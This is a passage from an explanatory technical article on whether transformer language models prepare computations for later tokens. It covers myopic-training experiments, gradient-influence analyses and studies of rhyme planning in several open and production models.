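Wu and colleagues trained ordinary and myopic models on 30 million sequences for each of four values of $p$. They measured the Huber loss, a version of squared error that limits the effect of large errors, and divided it by $p$ to adjust for how often the sines are needed. A model that always outputs zero has an adjusted loss of 1.26.

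| $p$ | Myopic model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 1.0 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

At $p = 0.3$, the ordinary model's loss was more than 300 times lower than the myopic model's. At $p = 0.01$, it was still 11 times lower, although about nine in ten of the sines would never be used. At $p = 1$, the myopic model did no better than a model that always outputs zero.

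Wu and colleagues couldn't tell from the losses which method the ordinary models used, so they fitted linear probes, which are linear regressions that predict a quantity from a hidden state. A probe can mislead if it does the computation itself, but a linear probe can't compute $\sin(10\,x_n)$ from $x_n$ because the correlation between them is below $10^{-20}$.

Before the first layer, the state at position $n$ correlated only with $x_n$. After the first layer, it also correlated with $\sin(10\,x_n)$, but not with the sines from earlier positions. After the second, it correlated with those too, and all ten sines showed the same pattern across the neurons, as they would if a single direction in the hidden state held their sum. This sequence matches the steps of the pre-caching method. In the myopic model examined, the correlations suggested a crude version of brute force.

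Ordinary training can therefore teach a model to prepare for later tokens, even when most of the prepared values are never used. But the task excludes breadcrumbs, so the result can't show how often models prepare when the current prediction already requires features that are useful later.

### Multiplication

Multiplication is a more natural task with a similar structure. The two numbers come first, and working on their product doesn't help predict their remaining digits. Myopic training therefore does little to reward a model for starting to multiply before the answer begins, while an ordinary model can learn to start as the digits arrive.

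Wu and colleagues trained both kinds of model from scratch on 10 million problems with numbers of up to eight digits. They used the architecture of GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter version of OpenAI's 2019 model. They made each digit its own token, wrote each number with its ones digit first, and padded all the numbers with zeros to the same length. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

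| Digits in first number | Digits in second number | Ordinary accuracy | Myopic accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| 4 | 7 | 100% | 34% | 65 |
| 4 | 8 | 99% | 26% | 73 |
| 7 | 4 | 96% | 60% | 36 |
| 8 | 4 | 51% | 41% | 10 |
| 8 | 5 | 6% | 5% | 1 |

Both models solved nearly every problem when the first number had three digits or fewer, and both failed on the largest pairs. In between, the ordinary model was far ahead, for example by 53 points on two five-digit numbers. (The gaps are calculated from unrounded accuracies.)

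The size of the gap depends on how hard the problem is for the model. If the problem is easy, the model can do all the work once the answer begins. If it is too hard, preparation doesn't help enough to produce a fully correct answer. Either case can produce a gap near zero, so a small gap isn't evidence on its own that a model has no use for preparation. In a variant of the experiment, extra zeros in the padding helped the ordinary model and hurt the myopic one.

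### GPT-2 on ordinary text

To study ordinary language, Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 small architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset, cutting each sequence to 64 tokens. Besides an ordinary and a myopic model, they trained two others. The "local myopic" model takes its past states from the frozen ordinary model, which gives an estimate of the local myopia bonus. For the last model, they set the keys and values of all earlier positions to zero, so it has no access to them.

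| Model | Loss in nats per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Local myopic | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The myopia gap is $3.40 - 3.28 = 0.12$ nats, so the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability, using a geometric average.

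Compared with the last row, access to earlier positions lowers the loss by $5.33 - 3.28 = 2.05$ nats for the ordinary model and $5.33 - 3.40 = 1.93$ nats for the myopic one. The myopic model therefore keeps about 94% of the benefit ($1.93 / 2.05$), although training never rewarded any position for helping a later one. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in language models of this size.

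Not all of the 94% is reused computation. In the first layer, attention reads the vectors of earlier tokens before any layer has processed them. Knowing which words came before is a large advantage over seeing only the current one, and it requires no work at the earlier positions. The brute-force method in the sine task reads the past in this way. To separate this advantage from reused computation, one could train another model in which each position can read only the unprocessed token vectors of earlier positions. Without that comparison, we know that 94% of the benefit survives without training for preparation, but not how much of that comes from breadcrumbs in the strict sense.

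The myopia gap of 0.12 nats is not negligible by the usual standards of language modeling. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary transformers of several sizes on web text, using GPT-2's tokenizer. Going from 131 million to 379 million parameters lowered the loss by 0.21 nats. The comparison is rough because the text and sequence lengths differ from those in the GPT-2 experiment, but it suggests that the myopia gap is a little more than half the improvement from nearly tripling a model's size.

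The gap also varied with position. On a sample of 100,000 tokens from books, the overall loss was 4.67 for the ordinary model and 4.77 for the myopic one. The myopic model did better at the start of a sequence, because its weights are trained only for the current prediction and there are hardly any earlier tokens to use. It quickly fell behind as the number of earlier tokens grew. Preparing for later tokens therefore makes the current prediction somewhat worse, but improves later predictions by more.

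The local myopia bonus suggests that preparing for later tokens only slightly worsens a position's own prediction. When each position could read the ordinary model's past states without having to prepare anything itself, the loss fell by just 0.02 nats. However, the bonus is defined as the largest possible improvement, which a single training run may not find.

### Does preparation grow with scale?

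Wu and colleagues then trained ordinary and myopic versions of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 10 million 64-token sequences from the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. The myopia gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upward. They take this as evidence that pre-caching matters more in larger models and is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

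Unlike the GPT-2 experiment, the Pythia experiment started from models that had already gone through ordinary training. Wu and colleagues did this for all the Pythia runs because about 640 million tokens is too little to train the larger models from scratch. The starting checkpoints may contain circuits that compute a result at one position and use it at a later one. Myopic training doesn't reward the first half of such a circuit, and if updates for the current token overwrite it, the second half loses its input. The measured gap may therefore include damage that the model hasn't trained long enough to repair, and larger models may have more of these circuits to lose.

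The gap could also understate how much the model depends on preparation. Myopic training stops rewarding preparation but penalizes it only where it competes with the current prediction, so some of the old preparation may survive a short training run. The trend with model size could reflect real growth in pre-caching, growing damage, or both. Separating them would require training larger models myopically from the beginning.

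Another limitation is that all the language experiments used 64-token sequences. A position in such a sequence has on average about 32 later positions that could benefit from its work, compared with about 2,048 in a 4,096-token sequence. Most of the more distant positions may gain little or nothing from any one earlier result. But the myopic GPT-2 model fell further behind as the number of earlier tokens grew, so the 64-token experiments may understate the gap for models that read whole documents.

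### What a small gap can hide

Even a precisely measured gap shows only the net of two effects, which Wu and colleagues separate in an appendix. The myopia bonus is the improvement in current predictions when positions ignore the future. The myopia malus is the harm to later predictions when earlier positions no longer prepare results for them. The gap is the malus minus the bonus.

The same gap can result from very different amounts of preparation for later tokens. If ignoring the future improves current predictions by 0.40 nats and worsens later ones by 0.52, the gap is 0.12, and the ordinary model devotes a good deal of its capacity to preparation. If the two figures are 0.02 and 0.14, the gap is still 0.12, but the model devotes very little capacity to preparation. Measuring the two parts directly would require a separate optimization for each position, so Wu and colleagues use the local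 bonus as a substitute. Their figure of 0.02 for GPT-2 suggests the second case.

Monea and colleagues tested the conflict between preparing for later tokens and predicting the next one by changing the architecture to separate the two jobs. Their model inserts an extra token after every ordinary one and makes its prediction there. Keys and values from ordinary tokens stay available to later positions, but those from the extra tokens can be read only within a short window, here 64 tokens. The ordinary columns can therefore specialize in storing information for later, and the extra ones in predicting the next token.

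With contexts of 4,096 tokens, this design lowered the loss at all five sizes that Monea and colleagues tried, by 0.042 nats at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion. But the extra column also gives the model more computation, so they trained a control with the same number of columns in which the extra one did both jobs. The control improved on the standard model by 0.021 nats at the smallest size and 0.048 at the largest. Subtracting this leaves about 0.02 nats for the separation itself at every size, so in these experiments only the benefit of extra computation grew with scale. The figures come from single training runs, though a repeat with three random seeds at 131 million parameters, on half as much text, gave a similar difference of 0.015 nats.

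This 0.02 equals the local myopia bonus of GPT-2, but the two numbers measure different things. The local bonus comes from freeing a position from preparing anything, while its past states still come from an ordinary model. The separated design also gives the preparing columns more freedom, which seems to affect what they store. When Monea and colleagues limited the long-lasting stored states to the most recent 64 tokens, the loss rose 1.4 to 2.2 times as much in the separated model as in the control, because the separated model's predictions relied more on what distant columns had stored.

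Both results suggest that in models of up to about two billion parameters, the conflict between predicting the next token and preparing for later ones raises the loss by only a few hundredths of a nat. They don't establish how much preparation happens, since a network with spare capacity can prepare a great deal without hurting its current predictions. Shared weights also make preparation harder to identify, because even a myopic model can compute something useless at one position if the same weights learned to compute it for another.

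### Later myopic models

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) repeated myopic training on a smaller scale and found a much larger gap. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, they trained tiny GPT-2-like models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4, again using 64-token samples. The ordinary models reached a loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29, a gap of 0.76 nats. This means the ordinary models gave the correct token more than twice as much probability on average. Rofin and colleagues conclude that generating coherent text requires pre-caching.

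A gap six times that of GPT-2 would be surprising if small models hardly pre-cached. But the two experiments used different data, models and methods. Rofin and colleagues say they block the gradient after the model computes the keys and values of earlier positions, whereas the original method blocks it before. Their method therefore prevents later errors from training the matrices that turn earlier hidden states into keys and values, which the original method allows. Besides removing the training incentive to prepare for later tokens, this may make the model worse at using earlier ones. So the two gaps are not directly comparable, and the larger one may overstate the value of preparation.

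Rofin and colleagues also gave two-layer models a task that resembles looking up a pattern in earlier text. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half is drawn from the tokens that most often followed the token "A" in the first half. To solve the task, the first layer can record at each position whether the preceding token was "A", and the second layer can then collect the tokens at the marked positions. In the random half, this record does not help predict the next token, and the myopic models failed to learn the task.

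Transformers repeat phrases from earlier text using a similar two-step mechanism called an induction head. In real language, however, the preceding word often helps predict the next one, so even a myopic model may record it. The same circuit can therefore depend on pre-caching in an artificial task and on breadcrumbs in ordinary text.

A hidden state can reveal tokens beyond the next one, and Rofin and colleagues tested whether pre-caching explains this in Gemma 2 2B, an ordinarily trained Google model. They removed individual features from its hidden states and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. They also trained linear readouts to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. If pre-caching were the explanation, the features with the largest relative effect on later predictions should also contribute most to the readouts. The correlation was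 negative, which Rofin and colleagues call strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

The result is good evidence that reading upcoming tokens from a hidden state does not, by itself, show preparation, but it is weaker evidence that preparation is rare. A position can prepare information that doesn't identify any particular upcoming token, such as a running total or the fact that a bracket is still open, and a readout trained to predict the next few tokens could easily miss it.

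## Which training signals create features the next token does not need?

A transformer runs the same weights at every position, so once a model has learned to compute a feature where it is useful, it tends to compute that feature elsewhere too, even where it helps predict neither the next token nor a later one. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. Pre-caching and breadcrumbs don't cover this case, because both describe features that help with a current or later prediction.

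In their analysis, a feature is the dot product of a hidden state with a fixed direction $w$, a single number that varies with the text. It counts as useless for the next token if some optimal predictor of that token doesn't compute it. A particular model may still use such a feature, since the definition depends only on what a good prediction requires.

### Splitting the gradient at one hidden state

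Rofin and colleagues choose one hidden state, $h_{i,l}$, and sort the training signal by its relation to that state. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and let $\bar\ell_j$ be the same loss when the gradient calculation treats $h_{i,l}$ as a constant. The two losses are equal, but the gradient of $\bar\ell_j$ lacks every path that runs through the chosen state. Subtracting one gradient from the other isolates those paths:

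$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct} &= \nabla_\theta \ell_i - \nabla_\theta \bar\ell_i \\
\text{pre-cached} &= \sum_{j>i} \left(\nabla_\theta \ell_j - \nabla_\theta \bar\ell_j\right) \\
\text{shared} &= \sum_{j} \nabla_\theta \bar\ell_j
\end{aligned}$$

The three lines add up exactly to the full gradient. The terms with a bar cancel, except at positions before $i$. The bar makes no difference there because the causal mask keeps $h_{i,l}$ from affecting those losses.

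For a chosen state at "keys" in the text "The doors were open. The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the direct part comes from the error in predicting the next word, "to". The error in predicting "are" reaches the state through attention and belongs to the pre-cached part. The error in predicting "were" after "doors" belongs to the shared part. It never passes through the state at "keys", but it can train the lower layers to encode that a noun is plural, and because the same weights run at "keys", the update changes the state there as well.

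These parts don't exactly match the triangle of gradient terms that Wu and colleagues use, which classifies each term by the position whose weights change. The direct part for "keys" includes paths that continue through attention into the column for the preceding "The", and for that column the same work is preparation. The shared part contains everything that bypasses the chosen state, which can include pre-caching at other positions, so a large shared part doesn't rule out that the model is preparing for later tokens.

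### Adding up influence over training

To find out which part of the gradient produced a feature, Rofin and colleagues track how far the feature is from its value in the finished model. With $\theta^*$ as the final weights, they define the feature mismatch as

$$R(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot h_{i,l}(\theta) - w \cdot h_{i,l}(\theta^*)\right)^2$$

The influence of a part $G$ of the gradient is the rate at which the mismatch changes as the weights move along $G$:

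$$I(G) = \left.\frac{d}{d\varepsilon} R(\theta + \varepsilon G)\right|_{\varepsilon = 0} = \nabla_\theta R \cdot G$$

Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction, by $-\eta G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A positive influence therefore means that this part of the update brings the feature closer to its final value. The mismatch ends at zero, so the influences over all training steps $t$ account for the mismatch at the start:

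$$R(\theta_0) \approx \eta \sum_t \left(I_{\text{direct},t} + I_{\text{pre-cached},t} + I_{\text{shared},t}\right)$$

The sum is approximate because it treats the mismatch as linear within each step. If the mismatch starts at 2.0 and the three sums, after multiplying by $\eta$, are 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, then pre-caching accounts for 1.2 of the 2.0, or 60% of the feature's development. A sum can be negative if that part of the gradient mostly pushed the feature away from where it ended up.

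These experiments use Adam, an optimizer that averages recent gradients and scales each weight's step separately. The scaling depends on the whole gradient, so the steps for its three parts can't be computed independently. Rofin and colleagues keep a separate running average for each part and apply the same scaling to all three, so that the three steps add up to the real one.

The calculation requires the final model, so they train every model twice. After the first run, they fit linear probes to get the directions $w$. They then repeat the run with the same initial weights and data order, and compute the influences at every batch. This is practical only for small models.

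### Two toy tasks

Rofin and colleagues first tried the method on two-layer models and sequences with only three kinds of token. In the Majority task, the first ten tokens are random and the next ten are drawn from the most common tokens among the first ten. A single attention layer can solve this by averaging over the tokens so far. The feature of interest is "the most frequent token so far", which doesn't help predict the next token until the tenth position, because the first ten tokens are random.

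In Conditioned Majority, the pattern-lookup task from the earlier myopic experiments, the second half depends on which tokens most often followed "A". The feature here is "the preceding token is A".

Myopic training blocks pre-caching. To block circuit sharing, Rofin and colleagues gave the first ten positions one set of weights and the remaining positions another, while still letting the later positions read the earlier keys and values. With both blocks in place, no error in the second half can affect the weights that process the first. Each model's accuracy on the first token of the second half, averaged over ten random seeds, was:

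| Task | Ordinary | Separate weights | Myopic | Myopic, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

In both tasks, probes recovered the feature from the first half least well when both blocks were in place. Removing either block made the feature easier to recover, so each route can create a feature that the current prediction doesn't need.

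Circuit sharing couldn't help the myopic models on Conditioned Majority. The first step of the two-step circuit records that the preceding token was "A". This record is useful only at later positions, and myopic training blocks the training signal from those positions. Sharing can spread a feature from a position where it helps predict the next token to one where it doesn't, but this record doesn't help predict the next token at any position. The same argument applies to any circuit whose first step is useless for predicting the next token at every position.

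An accuracy of 0.76 is still a partial success. With three kinds of token, a random guess is right at least a third of the time, and more often when tokens tie for first place. The myopic models may have used a shortcut, such as choosing the token that was most common overall.

The influence sums for Majority matched expectations. In the first half the feature came mostly from sharing, and the direct part became the main source at the tenth token, where the model first needs the feature. For Conditioned Majority, a task built to require preparation, pre-caching produced the feature in the model with separate weights. The ordinary model showed no clear pattern, so the method doesn't always identify preparation even in such a task. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model found a less robust solution than the two-step circuit.

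### Board squares that don't affect the next move

In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8-by-8 board and capturing the pieces they trap. OthelloGPT is a transformer that learns to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without seeing a board. Early research found that probes could recover the board from the model's hidden states. Later work found this internal board unreliable, especially for telling apart positions that allow the same next moves.

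Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer version on 5.12 million random games. They called an occupied square useful if changing the owner of its piece would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. They then measured the influence on the 16 central squares at every fourth move. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the summed influence:

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
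|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the pre-cached and shared influences are both positive, but the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, so the model learns these squares without detectable help from the current prediction. It learns them less well than useful squares, which also have the direct signal. Probes recovered useful squares better at every layer, and the gap widened toward the top of the network. This weaker learning would explain why the internal board is least reliable where the legal moves don't depend on it.

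Most of the influence on useless squares came from sharing. At the midpoints of the intervals, sharing contributed about 6.4 of a total of 7.2, pre-caching 1.8 and the direct part −1.0. Pre-caching, the route through the square's own state at that moment, supplied only a quarter of the total even though Othello seems to offer plenty of reason to prepare, since a square that is irrelevant now may decide a move ten turns later.

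That share probably understates how much the model depends on preparation. When Rofin and colleagues trained OthelloGPT myopically, training was less stable, the model never matched the ordinary model's performance, and probes recovered the board much less accurately. Myopic training removes preparation at every position, including preparation that the influence method would count as direct or shared for a particular state.

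All these Othello results come from a single training run, so the confidence intervals can't include variation between runs. The influences also varied a good deal between stages of the game.

### Syntax without pre-caching

On TinyStories, the children's stories on which the myopic models did much worse, most of the features Rofin and colleagues examined still formed without pre-caching. They labeled every token with its part of speech and grammatical role, and took the ten most common labels of each kind as features. Probes recovered these features about equally well from myopic and ordinary models. In the ordinary models, the direct influence on these features was significantly larger than the pre-cached influence at all four layers.

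This makes sense if syntax usually matters right away. Whether the current word is an adjective or a verb strongly affects what can come next, so computing this feature already helps predict the next token, and later positions can reuse it as a breadcrumb.

One other feature, how far into the original story a token was, behaved differently. Rofin and colleagues tested whether hidden states contain this information, which the models had to infer from the content because they saw only 64-token excerpts. In the two middle layers, the pre-cached influence on this feature was larger than the direct influence, and it appeared abruptly partway through training, possibly when a circuit that uses the feature formed.

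So only one of the 21 features showed signs of depending on pre-caching, and that feature alone can't plausibly explain a loss difference of 0.76 nats. The myopic models must also lack things the probes didn't look for. The claim that coherent text requires pre-caching also rests on the loss, which measures a story's coherence only indirectly.

### Two places to stop the gradient

The GPT-2 experiment by Wu and colleagues and the TinyStories experiment both used 64-token sequences and models trained from scratch, but other differences between them could help explain why the myopia gaps were so far apart:

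| | Wu and colleagues | Rofin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | MS MARCO | TinyStories |
| Layers and vector width | 12 layers, 768 numbers | 4 layers, 128 numbers |
| Training sequences | 4.6 million, seen once | 256,000, seen about four times |
| Weight updates | about 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Where the gradient stops | before the key and value matrices | after them, as described |
| Ordinary loss | 3.28 | 2.53 |
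| Myopic loss | 3.40 | 3.29 |

If the Pythia trend held at this scale, we would expect the opposite result from model size alone, because the gap in Pythia grew with the number of parameters. But a network with few layers may depend more on earlier positions because it can do little computation at each one. Training time could also matter. If myopic models learn more slowly, they would look worse after 1,000 updates than they would after longer training.

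The place where the gradient stops is another possible explanation. With $W_K$ for the matrix that turns the hidden state $h_j$ into a key, and "stop" for an operation that treats its contents as a constant, the two procedures are:

$$k_j = W_K\,\text{stop}(h_j) \quad \text{(2024)} \qquad\qquad k_j = \text{stop}(W_K h_j) \quad \text{(2026)}$$

Values work the same way, with their own matrix. In the 2024 version, an error at a later position $i$ can still improve $W_K$, and so determine which aspects of $h_j$ can be looked up.

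In the 2026 version, that error can't change $W_K$. The key and value matrices learn only from cases in which a position attends to itself. Training can still adjust a later position's query and how that position processes the values it receives, but the keys and values have not been trained to be read from other positions. In the sentence about the keys, the column for "keys" might encode the plural for its own prediction, and the column for "cabinet" might still fail to retrieve it. The measured gap would count this failure as missing preparation.

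This explanation depends on a one-sentence description of the procedure. Rofin and colleagues present their method as the one from 2024, so their program may stop the gradient at the earlier point. It is also unclear how much the difference would matter. In the Majority task, the myopic models with separate weights reached 96% accuracy, even though errors in the second half could not train the keys and values of the first half. But that task has only three kinds of token, which almost any matrix would keep distinguishable, while a story contains far more for attention to find. Training the TinyStories models once with each version would show how much of the 0.76 comes from the cut.

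### A measure for finished models

Retraining a large model to record its gradients is too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B Rofin and colleagues used a measure that needs only the finished network. They remove a feature $w$ from the hidden state at position $i$ and compare the model's predictions with and without it. Let $d_j$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions of token $j$, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ that is zero if they are identical. Then

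$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

$Q(w)$ is the total effect on later tokens divided by the effect on the next token. If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.2 nats and the three after it by 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 nats, then $Q(w) = 0.2/0.2 = 1$.

$Q(w)$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence. Both kinds of influence pass through the same hidden state, so the factor from everything below that state cancels. The ratio then depends on how strongly the state affects later losses compared with the next-token loss, and removing the feature measures this. The derivation assumes that the effects are roughly linear and that the model's predictions match the true probabilities. It also applies only near the final weights, so $Q(w)$ may not reflect how the feature arose earlier in training. Circuit sharing doesn't enter the ratio because its gradients never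 pass through the state.

Rofin and colleagues took the features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 16,384 features at layer 15. They removed each feature at the token where it was most active and followed the predictions over a window of ten tokens. They then discarded the features whose removal had little effect on any prediction, which left 14,565.

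$Q(w)$ ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000, and the features at both ends were mostly about code. The highest value belonged to a feature for class and method definitions, and the lowest to one for HTML or CSS that refers to scripts and stylesheets. A feature for the article "An" had a value of 0.011, which makes sense because "An" helps a lot in predicting how the next word begins but little in predicting the words after that.

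To test the pattern, Rofin and colleagues had a language model sort the features by their descriptions. $Q(w)$ varied more among features related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure, where the standard deviation of its logarithm was 1.63, than among the rest, where it was 1.23. The researchers also strengthened individual features while the model they were studying generated text. Strengthening features with high $Q(w)$ produced more code and punctuation, but strengthening those with low $Q(w)$ did not.

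Rofin and colleagues see this as consistent with the idea that formal text requires pre-caching, since parsing code means tracking nested structures that matter many tokens later. That is plausible, but the ratio $Q(w)$ can also be large because its denominator is tiny. Code has many tokens that the syntax makes nearly certain, and removing a feature just before one of them barely changes the next prediction, whatever the feature is for. They average the ratio over several texts, so one such case can dominate a feature's score.

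### Why readable future tokens are weak evidence of preparation

In Gemma 2 2B, the features that contributed most to the readouts of future tokens tended to have low $Q(w)$. Rofin and colleagues measured a feature's contribution by how close its direction was to the directions the readouts used, and this measure correlated negatively with $Q(w)$ at every distance they tested.

In the phrase "New York City", for example, recognizing that the text is probably about the city helps a model predict "York" after "New". A readout can use the same information to predict "City", although the model computed it entirely to predict "York". Topic, style and grammar also help predict several upcoming tokens. The correlation depends on $Q(w)$, with all its weaknesses, but it used only the rank order of the features, so a few very large values can't have produced it.

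More elaborate ways of reading hidden states have the same problem. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses the hidden states for the text so far into a short code and estimates how much information that code carries about tokens the model generates later. In a grammar task, the information decreased steadily with distance. In a path-finding task, it stayed high for distant tokens, which the paper interprets as "deliberate allocation of capacity toward future outputs".

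But in a path-finding problem, the first step may depend on the whole route. A model can choose the correct branch at a fork by working backward from the goal, in which case it computes the later steps as part of predicting the next token. The information about those steps would be a breadcrumb, even though the model has worked out the path in advance. Training the same model myopically, with the gradient stopped before the key and value matrices, would help separate the two cases. If the code still carried as much information about the later steps, the need to choose the first step would be enough to explain it.

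## What do trained language models store at one token and read at another?

Comparing a model with a myopic copy requires a second training run, which is too expensive for most models in use. Researchers who study trained models instead change a hidden state at one position and check whether the output at a later position changes as they predicted. If it does, the later position was using something stored at the earlier one, but the test usually doesn't show whether this reuse comes from pre-caching or from breadcrumbs.

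### What a single hidden state reveals

An early experiment of this kind used GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) took the hidden state at the last token of a text such as "Madison Square Garden is located in", replaced the state at the same layer of an unrelated prompt's last token with it, and let the model continue. If the model wrote "New York City", the transplanted state must have held information about "York" and "City" as well as "New".

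The test used 1,000 tokens at which the model had correctly predicted the next token. The table gives the best accuracy for tokens beyond the next one. The learned prompt is ten vectors tuned to bring out the information in the state.

| Method | One beyond the next | Two beyond | Three beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant into a handwritten prompt | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Transplant into a learned prompt | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |
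| Linear prediction of the later hidden state | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |

The learned prompt was more than twice as accurate as a baseline based only on which token usually follows another. The linear method gets worse with distance and the transplants don't, probably because the transplant test supplies the correct tokens in between. For example, the prompt already contains "New York" when the model has to produce "City".

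These results show what later positions could reuse. In the original text, the column that predicts "City" may get its information from other positions or compute it again. Decoding a future token also isn't enough to show planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe can predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning. They count a stored representation as a plan only if it causes the later token and also shapes the words leading up to it.

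### Rhymes at the line break

The best-known evidence of that kind comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model released by Anthropic in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They analyzed the model using a second network that approximates its feedforward layers with 30 million features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

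To test whether the model used these features, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both and added one for "green", taken from another poem, at each position in turn. Only the change at the line break affected the final word, so the other positions serve as a control. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the injected word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan.

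The stored word also affects the words the model writes before it. The "rabbit" features promote a comparison, so the model writes "like a starving rabbit". Suppressing them makes the model write a phrase that fits "habit" instead.

This is clear evidence of reuse, and of planning in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't settle whether the model is pre-caching. If the target word helps the model choose the words before it, predicting those earlier words may also have trained the model to store it. Pre-caching is plausible because the rhyme comes seven words after the line break. A breadcrumb explanation would require the stored word to help predict the first word of the line, and the published experiments don't measure how much it helps.

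### Most open models don't store the rhyme there

Later studies used simpler methods to look for the same mechanism in open models. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they averaged the hidden states over 85 first lines with each ending and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference to a single hidden state steers the model from one rhyme to the other.

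Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The last-word result is weak evidence for Maar and colleagues' conclusion that implicit planning is universal. That word sets the rhyme, so changing its hidden state may do little more than make the first line appear to end differently.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 models. Using a method called activation patching, they replaced the hidden states at one position with those from a poem whose first line had a different rhyme, then counted how often the second line used the new rhyme. The table shows the results for four of the models when they replaced the states at all layers, with 100 samples per figure.

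| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the hidden state at the line break to produce the rhyme, although linear probes could also recover the coming rhyme word from that state in the largest Qwen and Llama models. A hidden state can therefore contain decodable information about a later token even if later positions never get it from that state.

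In Gemma-3-27B, changing the last word's state in the early layers redirects the rhyme. Around layer 30 this stops working, and changing the line break's state begins to redirect the rhyme instead. Patching the line break at layer 33 alone changed the rhyme in 63% of samples. The 95% interval is wide (48% to 78%) because there were only five pairs of poems. Changing the state of the comma between the last word and the line break had almost no effect.

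Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of this information. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads moved from the last word to the line break, the rhyme changed in 57% of samples. Changing random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did patching feedforward layers at the line break. The column for the line break therefore seems to relay the rhyme more than compute it, even though the rhyme is stored there.

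Gemma 2 9B uses the line break but the larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't, so model size can't be the whole explanation. Training or architecture must also matter, though neither study identifies the cause.

### Late retrieval and improvisation

Models that don't keep the rhyme at the line break must find it another way, and Hanna and Ameisen traced one in Alibaba's Qwen3 models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters in their main experiments). At the end of the first line, features represent the sound of the last word, such as "-ayed". The larger models make little use of these features while writing most of the second line. Near the end of that line, other features mark that the ending is close and direct attention back to the first line, from which the model retrieves the sound.

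To check this, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and injected those of a different couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without intervention, the largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. Steering also changed the words before the new rhyme but didn't make the rhyme more likely through them, since a steered model reached it just as often from its original words as from those it had written under steering.

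So Qwen3 reuses a stored sound, but most of the line it writes doesn't depend on that sound. The experiment doesn't show why the model computes the sound. Predicting the comma after "stayed" hardly requires it, which suggests that the model computes it in preparation for later tokens, but circuit sharing could also explain it.

Maar and colleagues did find signs that models choose a line's earlier words to fit its rhyme. They took second lines that models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the models fill in the ending. The models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often other rhymes appeared. The disagreement may come partly from the last few words of the line. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads that read the last word and the line break accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples,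 and they mattered mostly toward the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that, in some couplets, features for a word such as "night" became active just before "in the night", which would be planning over a short phrase rather than a whole line.

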